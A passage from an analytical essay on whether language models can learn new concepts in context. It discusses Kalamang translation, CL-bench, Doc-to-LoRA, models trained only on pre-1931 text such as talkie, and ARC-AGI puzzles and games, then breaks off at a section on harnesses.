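The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but provide nearly all of its value. For translation into Kalamang, using the whole book gave a score 3.6 points higher than using the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers presented the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each.

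The explanations roughly doubled the model's score, but this may be because they mention many Kalamang words in passing. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the material, which left no significant role for the grammar. In Guarani, a South American language that the model already had some ability in, the explanations lowered the score for translation from English, from 26.6 to 19.3. The researchers also trained a small translation model on the Kalamang examples for about an hour. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

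Gemini did make some use of grammar in other tasks, such as labelling each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical function. It labelled 40.1 per cent of the parts correctly with the whole book and 45.4 per cent with only the examples. Adding a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order, raised this slightly to 46.1 per cent.

The model copied from examples and got little from the explanations, which seems to support Byrnes, but the test gave it no chance to do what Alex described. Aycock and colleagues instructed the model to put its translation on the first line and ignored anything it wrote afterwards, so it could not work through the grammar in writing first. The model was also a small one from 2024, and the grammar's author wrote for linguists rather than learners. The researchers say that their results do not show that language models can't understand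 books.

Learning Kalamang also requires fewer new concepts than learning linear algebra. Kalamang has nouns, verbs and objects, which any language model knows from other languages, so the learner mainly needs new words and rules. Byrnes is most concerned with learning new concepts, so even a perfect score on Kalamang would not have refuted him.

### CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that covers many subjects and lets models reason at length. Experts wrote 500 sets of reading material that models could not have learned in training, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Some experts invented the content, such as the laws and court cases of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others altered real facts and definitions or used very recent and obscure sources. The sets average about 10,000 tokens and can reach 65,000. Without the material, a model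 solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks, so the answers can hardly have come from training.

Ten leading models of 2025, all of which reasoned before answering, solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores may be a poor guide to the best systems now.

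The scoring is also strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If a model had a 92 per cent chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, it would meet them all only 24 per cent of the time. A model with a score like GPT-5.1's could therefore be meeting most of the requirements in most of its answers.

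Dou and colleagues give an example with a manual for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command because it wasn't in the manual. But the alternative it offered left out the required request for airspace and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The answer met two of the four requirements. These omissions look more like carelessness than an inability to understand the manual's subject.

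Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 per cent ignored something in the material, 62 per cent misapplied something, and 35 per cent broke instructions about format, with many doing more than one of these. A later study, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), traced a large share of the requirements to their origins and found that 95.5 per cent of those came from the task or the material, where most were stated outright. Yet twelve methods for helping models use their context gave only limited gains over supplying the full text.

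The pattern across subjects fits Byrnes's view better than the overall score does. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on applying invented laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40 per cent. Most models solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks on invented mathematical systems, the closest thing in the test to his textbook. They averaged about 12 per cent on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment. But mathematics may just be harder, even for a solver who knows all the concepts.

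More reasoning made only a modest difference. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and on several kinds of task GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse. If written reasoning lets a model build up an understanding of new material step by step, as Alex proposed, one might expect a bigger effect. But nobody had trained these models specifically to explain new concepts to themselves, which was the part of his proposal that depended on reinforcement learning.

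Dou and colleagues interpret even these low scores as an early form of learning from context. They say the knowledge in each task is new, while the model supplies the reasoning needed to use it, which is close to the special-case view. Byrnes distinguishes learning something new from mixing familiar things in a new way, as anyone can do on hearing about a pink fuzzy microphone that falls from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies. He could reply that a fictional legal system still has courts, precedents and penalties. By his standard, a task would have to require new concepts that rest on other new concepts, several levels deep, and the scores don't separate such tasks from the rest.

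*CLBench-V* (2026), a related test that includes charts, maps and photographs, makes this kind of distinction. Its lowest level requires a model to find evidence in the material, the next to apply new information, and the highest to learn new knowledge and transfer it. A test with more levels, each building on concepts introduced in the previous one, would come closer to Byrnes's experiment without retraining a model.

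### From the context window to the weights

If new concepts have to be in a model's weights before it can build on them, engineers could try to put them there. Dwarkesh Patel also doubts that notes are enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares relying on them to teaching saxophone by having each student try once, write down what went wrong, and pass the notes to another beginner.

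Simply training the model further on the new text has a drawback known as catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on continual learning from a news site about AI, explains that new training overwrites what a network already knows. A common precaution is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

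W′ = W + αBA,

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and α is a scaling factor. If W is 2,000 by 8,000, it has 16 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 2,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 8,000, so the addition needs only 80,000 numbers. The article likens such adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are useful for small changes but could not turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

An adapter also needs something to learn from. Context distillation uses the model as its own teacher. One copy sees a document c along with a question x, and another copy sees only the question. Training changes the second copy's weights from θ to θ′ so as to minimise

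KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ),

which measures how far apart the two copies' probabilities for an answer y are. For example, *bal* is the Kalamang word for dog. With a dictionary in its context, the model might give the answer "dog" a probability of 0.9, and without one 0.01. Training raises the second figure towards the first, until the model no longer needs the dictionary.

This takes a separate training run for every document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to avoid those runs. A reader posting as "mishka" put this Sakana AI system to Byrnes as a counterexample. The frozen language model processes the document once, and the second network converts the model's internal activations directly into an adapter. The researchers trained the second network on a very large number of documents, with questions and answers that language models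 had generated.

The first test hid a four-digit number in a long text. The language model, Gemma 2 2B, has a context window of about 8,000 tokens. With adapters, it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, though the network that generates the adapters had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model reached 82.5 per cent of the score it gets with the passage in its context window. Generating the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took over 100 seconds and scored lower. The model kept about 91 per cent of its score on questions that apply an explanation to a new situation, but only about 66 per cent on questions that require counting or arithmetic with details from the text.

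The method also worked on photographs. When the researchers used a vision-language model to read the input, the adapters let the text-only model sort photographs into ten categories with 75 per cent accuracy, although the second network had never been trained on images. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest a possible weakness, which is that an adapted model may answer every later question as if it were about the document.

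All these scores measure how much of the text's benefit remains after the text is removed from the context window. Distillation trains a model to behave as it would with the document in context, so it can't directly teach the model what it fails to understand with the document there. If Byrnes is right that the frozen model gains nothing from a linear algebra textbook, the adapter will have nothing useful to store.

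But distillation could get around the limit on layers if the model learned the book one chapter at a time. It would need to understand only the chapter on matrices from its context window. Distillation would then put that knowledge in the weights, where even the early layers could use it when the model read the chapter on matrix multiplication. Nobody has shown that this works for a whole subject, and errors in one chapter could carry over to the next. One reader of Byrnes's post proposed accumulating knowledge in a similar way, with adapters that could be as large as the model itself.

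Byrnes would call such a system a continual learner, but he does not expect it to get far. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. Another reader challenged this by citing a recent system for producing mathematics. Byrnes replied that the system relied on a program to check its proofs, whereas human mathematicians had long worked without one. He left the question to be settled later.

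Patel is more hopeful about a variant called on-policy self-distillation. The model attempts a real problem without the experience of an earlier session in its context, while a copy that does have that experience assigns its own probabilities to each token of the attempt. If the model's answer is y₁, y₂, and so on, training reduces the sum

Σₜ D( p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), p(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where c is the record of the session, x is the problem, and D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. In Doc-to-LoRA the informed copy writes the answers. Here the learner writes them, so it gets corrections for mistakes it would really make.

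Patel sees several advantages in this method over other kinds of training. It needs no checkable reward, and the model gets feedback on every token instead of once at the end. The model also learns to apply the lessons of the session without having to memorise the transcript. But after a serious mistake, the rest of the attempt follows a path the informed copy would never have taken, so that copy's feedback stops being useful. Having the informed copy rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards might fix this.

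Self-distillation requires, in Patel's words, "a model that can learn the right things within the context window." Patel treats this as largely achieved, but Byrnes denies that models can do it for a new subject. Self-distillation offers a way to keep and accumulate what a model learns from its context, so how far it can go depends on how much the model can learn there at each step.

Another obstacle is that updating weights normally takes far more examples than learning in context. Patel mentions the model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. It learns from use, but it takes in more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same skill from all of them, predicting which edits people will accept.

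By Patel's storage figures for Llama 3 70B, a textbook of 300,000 tokens would take up about 96 gigabytes in the context window, more than two-thirds the size of the model's weights. The book's share of the weights would be less than 3 kilobytes, about a page of plain text. The weights can hold a good knowledge of linear algebra only because the training data explains the subject many times over, with mostly the same content.

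Patel argues that learning on the job needs something between these extremes. One example is Doc-to-LoRA, which stores a text in an adapter. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Gemma needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the text in its context, but less than 50 megabytes with the adapter. The adapter used under 400 bytes per token, which is still thousands of times the space per training token in Llama's weights. At this length, however, the adapted model no longer recalled the hidden number reliably.

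## Language models trained only on text from before 1931

Researchers can train a model only on text written before a subject existed, instead of filtering that subject out of modern text. Text from before 1931 contains nothing about programming a digital computer, so if a model trained only on that text works out how to write a program, it can't be repeating a source.

Newly written test questions give weaker protection, because a modern model's training data usually contains the methods for answering them even if it doesn't contain the questions. Some researchers instead test modern models on disguised versions of old discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions.

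Replacing the names in a scientific problem may not stop a model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent, no better than chance, with replacements. But it still got relativity right every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that telling a modern model to answer as if it were living in the past does not reliably remove later knowledge either.

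### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie-1930-13b, the largest model of this kind that they knew of. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Llama 3 70B was trained on nearly 60 times as much text. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

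They also trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on modern web pages. Any difference between the two should come from the training text. The models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions concern things nobody knew in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

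The wording of a test can also put a model trained on old text at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Language Model from 1913* using HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, then had a modern model rewrite about two thousand of them in the prose of the period. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model, including their own, TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913.

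| Model | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2 | 54.0 |

The change of style reduced Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. Some of the old models' apparent lack of common sense is therefore unfamiliarity with modern prose, and modern models are likewise less familiar with old prose.

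### Learning Python from examples

Levine and colleagues then tested whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program one. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and a computer checks the answer by running it. The prompt also contained several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The researchers tested old and modern models in matched pairs, each trained with roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² arithmetic operations.

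Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and one success was enough. If a model has a probability p of being right on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which is 63 per cent even when p is only 1 per cent. By this generous measure, the old models still did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily as training compute increased. Every correct program was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

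The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoder, and the model had to write the decoder. The central expressions are:

`((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")` (encoder)

`((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")` (decoder)

Here `ord` gives a letter's code number, and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so the alphabet wraps around. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the encoder turns y (24) into 29, which wraps around to 3, or d. The decoder turns 3 into −2, which wraps back to 24. The two expressions differ by one character, which talkie changed correctly.

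Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model could have learned that idea in training, since books from before 1931 discuss ciphers and teach that subtraction undoes addition. If so, it applied an old idea in a notation it had never seen, much as the special-case view predicts. But the expression contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied the encoder and reversed one sign at random would be right a third of the time, and talkie had 100 attempts. The wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations, because a model that understood the task should rarely reverse either of the other two signs.

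The slow improvement with scale can also be interpreted in two ways. On the special-case view, larger models trained on more old text would write longer and more original programs. In support of this view, these models started with no knowledge of programming, and even the largest is small by current standards. GPT-3's use of examples in its context window also improved with size.

On the difference view, the larger models may only be better at copying and adjusting the examples. That could keep raising the score without any model becoming able to plan a ten-line program. The score can't settle the matter because it counts a one-line sum and an original program equally. It would be more useful to measure how much each correct program differs from everything in the prompt, and to check whether that difference grows with scale.

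Poor scanning probably does not account for all of the gap between the old and modern models, since the two did about equally well on language and numeracy. The modern models' training data included code, and much of their programming skill evidently depends on it. But this does not show that examples could never make up for the missing training. The old models were given only a handful of programs, with no explanation of how they work, whereas Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would provide whole textbooks.

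### Later facts in old text

Levine and colleagues call models like talkie contamination-free by construction, but their own checks show that some later facts got into the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains how this can happen. A 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, an editor may have added footnotes, or a library catalogue may give the wrong date.

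The researchers filtered the text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. An earlier talkie, with 7 billion weights, still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. But when someone asked it whether there would be a second world war, it answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." A model can evidently learn later facts even if its answer to an obvious question doesn't show them.

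Researchers therefore also measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. If the model gives a description of B bytes the probability P, its surprise is

−log₂ P / B

bits per byte. Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in several old models, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed none. They warn that this does not rule out leakage, and an average over many events could easily hide a few that the model had read about.

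They therefore also questioned the models about individual events. The chat version of talkie correctly described and dated 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and none of those after it. When the researchers ignored the date, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. The low scores on later events are reassuring, but the test can only detect facts that a model can recall. Talkie could not recall about half of the earlier events even when dates were ignored, so more facts may have leaked than the test detected.

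Later text also leaked into TypewriterLM's training data, despite extensive filtering. Luo and colleagues traced its information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running serials. The catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900, but according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version includes some later text. The project also trained a stricter version.

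The harm from text written after the cutoff depends on the test. A stray paragraph about the United Nations does not help a model write Python, but one footnote saying that gravity is the curvature of space and time could ruin an experiment on whether a model can discover general relativity.

### Bad scans and modern teachers

All of talkie's training text was scanned from paper, and the software that transcribed the scans made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, so the researchers are building their own transcription system.

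Turning talkie into a chatbot brought in modern influence more directly. The researchers first trained it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller talkie wrote in the style of list-based web articles. In the blog post *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) also notes that the chat version relies on modern models. Luo and colleagues limited this influence by restricting the answers in TypewriterLM's chat training to words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words, although Claude wrote some of the questions. The version of talkie without chat training avoids the problem, so it is the better subject for experiments on discovery.

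### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder experiment. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that succeeded would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

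It is less clear what would count as success. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguishes deriving a theory's consequences from arriving at its assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He argues that the hard part was imagining those assumptions, starting with the idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity.

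By this standard, a 1911 cutoff is too late. In 1907 Einstein published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun's gravity would bend light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have been trained on both papers, though probably not if its training text was all in English. Testing the leap that interests Zahavy would require an earlier cutoff, such as that of *GPT-1905*, whose training text ends just before Einstein published special relativity.

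Even with the 1911 cutoff, a great deal would remain to be discovered, and the bending of light offers a way to check for it. Einstein's 1911 reasoning implies that a ray grazing the sun bends by

2GM/(c²R),

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 0.87 arcseconds, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. General relativity gives twice as much, 1.75 arcseconds, because space is curved too. A model that only repeated the published argument would get the smaller number. It should also be able to explain the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit turns beyond what Newton's theory predicts.

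Zahavy doubts that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would ever look for such a theory. Newton's physics fitted almost every observation, and astronomers had explained Mercury's motion by proposing another planet, Vulcan. But a conflict between theories was another possible source of error. Gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory, while special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. This conflict was in the published literature by 1911, where a language model could have found it.

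The experimenters would also have to keep their own knowledge out of the test. Asking a model whether gravity might be a property of space would give away much of the answer. And if it wrote 100,000 speculative theories, readers who knew the right one could pick it out, so the model should have to choose its best theory and defend it. Hla's training process for GPT-1900 ends with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, and the rewards in such training can also lead a model towards later physics if they come from someone who knows it.

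Present models are too weak for a failure to mean much. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie did best when researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers. When models had to write their answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Other models trained on old text are smaller, including Ranke-4B, a family trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Levine and colleagues estimate that well over a trillion tokens of old text may be available, enough for a model to match the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie, with 13 billion weights, among the largest models of this kind.

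A success would be far more informative, but Hassabis's proposal, as reported, leaves open whether the system's weights must stay fixed while it works. A model that reached general relativity with fixed weights, using only its own notes, would be very strong evidence against Byrnes's position. If the system had to keep changing its weights as its ideas developed, success would be what Byrnes expects of a continual learner.

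## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

A model trained only on old text can't have learned about later discoveries, but it still knows a great deal that might help with any given problem. François Chollet instead designed puzzles that need hardly any knowledge. He had defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so his test had to use tasks that nobody could prepare for and limit what a solver needed to know at the start. He published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1.

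*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that each show the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, so guessing has almost no chance of working.

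In an invented example, the first input grid has two vertical bars, a blue one on the left that is three cells tall and a red one on the right that is one cell tall. The output keeps only the blue bar. In the second pair, the input has a green bar of two cells on the left and a red bar of four on the right, and the output keeps only the red one. This rules out "keep the blue bar" and "keep the bar on the left", but "keep the tallest bar" and "remove the shortest bar" still fit. The third input has bars of one, three and two cells, and only the bar of three remains, so the rule must be to keep the tallest bar. If the test grid has bars of two, five and four cells, the answer is a grid with only the bar of five.

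A solver needs to see each bar as a single object, count its cells and compare the results. Chollet relies on research by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke into "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects, shapes and small numbers that children typically acquire before the age of four. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. So the puzzles require knowledge, but nearly everyone has it. Chollet also published 400 training puzzles that together use every idea a solver needs.

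### Patel and Chollet on scale

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. It searched through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, rather than learning rules from data. This remained the main approach for three years, while language models did badly.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize, which offered over $1 million for better solutions, and Chollet discussed the puzzles on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel made the case that larger models might acquire the ability Chollet thought they lacked. Chollet replied that language models could become much more useful but were a dead end for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet explains in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet blamed the flow of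 money into language models and away from other approaches.

Each of them turned out to be partly right. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, despite years of growth in their size and training data. But OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning, made rapid progress from late 2024. On the day of o3's result, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. Both o1 and o3 are language models with further training, so the approach Chollet had called a dead end produced the first large advance on his test.

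### Four explanations for the gains

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but many of the rules involve several steps or depend on what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for the originals. The leading models scored around 3 per cent that spring, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31 per cent by the end of the year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November.

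Longer reasoning explains part of this rise. A model that writes out its reasoning can propose a rule, test it on the example pairs and try another. Chollet and Knoop's report quotes Claude Opus 4.5 writing that its solution might not satisfy a puzzle's constraints and that it will look again. But longer reasoning does not always help. On one of the original puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, used 138,000.

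Other developers put the cycle of proposing and testing into a separate program. Jeremy Berman's system has a language model write many candidate rules in plain English, checks them against the examples, and has the model revise the better ones. Eric Pang's system does the same with Python programs and keeps a library of useful pieces. The company Poetiq built a similar system around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The puzzles suit such methods because a program can check whether a candidate rule reproduces every cell of the example outputs.

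Test-time training, which changes a model's weights while it works on a problem, won the prize competitions of 2024 and 2025. One way of doing it is to hide the output of one example pair and train the network to predict it from the others, which means reducing

−Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other pairs),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output grids of pair i, and θ stands for the weights. Three pairs are very little data, but rotating, reflecting and recolouring them produces more. A square has eight rotations and reflections, and ten colours can swap places in 3,628,800 ways, so each puzzle has about 29 million versions with essentially the same rule. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, combined this method with artificial practice puzzles. Its model, which has 4 billion weights, scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

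Practice is the fourth explanation, and the biggest problem for the test. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the codes ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, though they can't tell whether Google included it deliberately or how much it helped.

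Knowing the colour code does not reveal the rule of an unseen puzzle, but a laboratory could prepare a model much further by having it invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that millions of such puzzles could cover the possible rules so densely that a hidden test puzzle would contain little that was new to the model. Similarly, in the regression experiments, a network trained on enough rules learned a procedure that worked for all the others of the same kind. A model prepared this way would still work out each answer, but Chollet intended the test to measure what a solver does without that preparation.

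These explanations overlap. Practice can teach a model how to reason about grids, and longer reasoning lets it search without a separate program. The published scores do not show how much each contributed.

### Solving puzzles with very little data

Some researchers have tried to solve the puzzles with almost no training data. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC has 76,000 weights, roughly a millionth of the number in Llama 3 70B. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone.

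CompressARC looks for the shortest complete description of the puzzle. Listing every cell of a 10-by-10 grid in ten random colours takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. If the grid is black apart from one red cell, it takes about 13 bits, of which 3.3 give the background colour, 6.6 the cell's position and 3.2 its colour. A rule that applies to every pair in a puzzle saves space in the same way, because a description needs to include it only once. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the network to reduce

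(bits to specify the network's solution) + (bits to correct its errors).

If the shortest description includes the true rule, the network can use that rule to fill in the missing grid. According to Chollet and colleagues, the network solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It solved 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, about as many as the leading language models had in spring 2025.

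Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is larger, with 7 million weights, but it also starts without pretraining. It begins with a draft answer y to a puzzle x and a set of working values z, then repeatedly updates both:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times, and then y ← f(y, z).

It does this up to 16 times, so it can correct mistakes in earlier drafts. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

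Neither network was trained on books or web pages, so broad knowledge isn't necessary for solving a fair number of these puzzles. But their designers did supply some relevant knowledge. For example, CompressARC's network has built-in symmetries, so it doesn't have to learn that swapping two colours throughout a puzzle leaves the rule unchanged.

On ARC-AGI-2, both are also far behind the large models of 2026, which score above 90 per cent. Broad knowledge might explain the difference, but the large models also have far more weights, reason at length and have probably practised on similar puzzles. Training a large model only on abstract data would help separate these causes. So far, the small networks are evidence against the claim that solving a new problem always requires a large store of procedures from earlier training.

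They also fit one part of the difference view, because CompressARC solves each puzzle by changing its weights. But it discards those weights afterwards, so it doesn't build on what it has learned, which Byrnes thinks a real continual learner must do.

### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

In their analysis of the 2025 results, Chollet and colleagues argue that AI systems can reliably automate a task if their pretraining covered the subject well enough and there is some way to check answers. They cite that year's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a perfect score at a major programming contest, and the progress on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the models' reasoning, unlike that of humans, is tied to their knowledge. Like Karpathy, they want researchers to find ways to separate reasoning from knowledge.

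The successes they list involve subjects with abundant training data and clear answers. But AI companies concentrate on these subjects because it is easier to train models on them, so the pattern is better evidence of where models have succeeded so far than of where they must fail. The claim about people also seems too strong. Someone who has never studied linear algebra can't reason about eigenvectors. Human reasoning looks independent of knowledge on ARC-AGI partly because everyone who takes the test already has the core knowledge it requires.

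Supporters of the special-case view would also expect reasoning to depend on knowledge, but they disagree with Chollet about how widely a model's stored procedures apply. He and his colleagues wrote in January 2026 that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. ARC Prize's next test was meant to show how much of this ability machines still lacked.

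### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and has up to five keys to press, and can also undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

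Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. To check that a new game was different enough from the others, they compared programs for solving them. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. They also tried to ensure that random play would rarely complete a level.

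ARC Prize published 25 games as demonstrations and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and different from the public ones, so that practising on the public set would be less useful. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public set.

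A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a player completes a level in a actions and a typical successful human tester took h, the score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A player that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a player completes only the first three and takes twice as many actions as a person on each, its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10 per cent. Reasoning between moves does not lower a model's score, however long it takes, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needed.

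At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.50 per cent. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the next two models 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, but scores then rose very quickly.

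| Month (2026) | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The harness, in the last column, is the program that shows the model each new grid and passes its chosen action back to the game. It matters a great deal because it also determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

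### The dispute over harnesses

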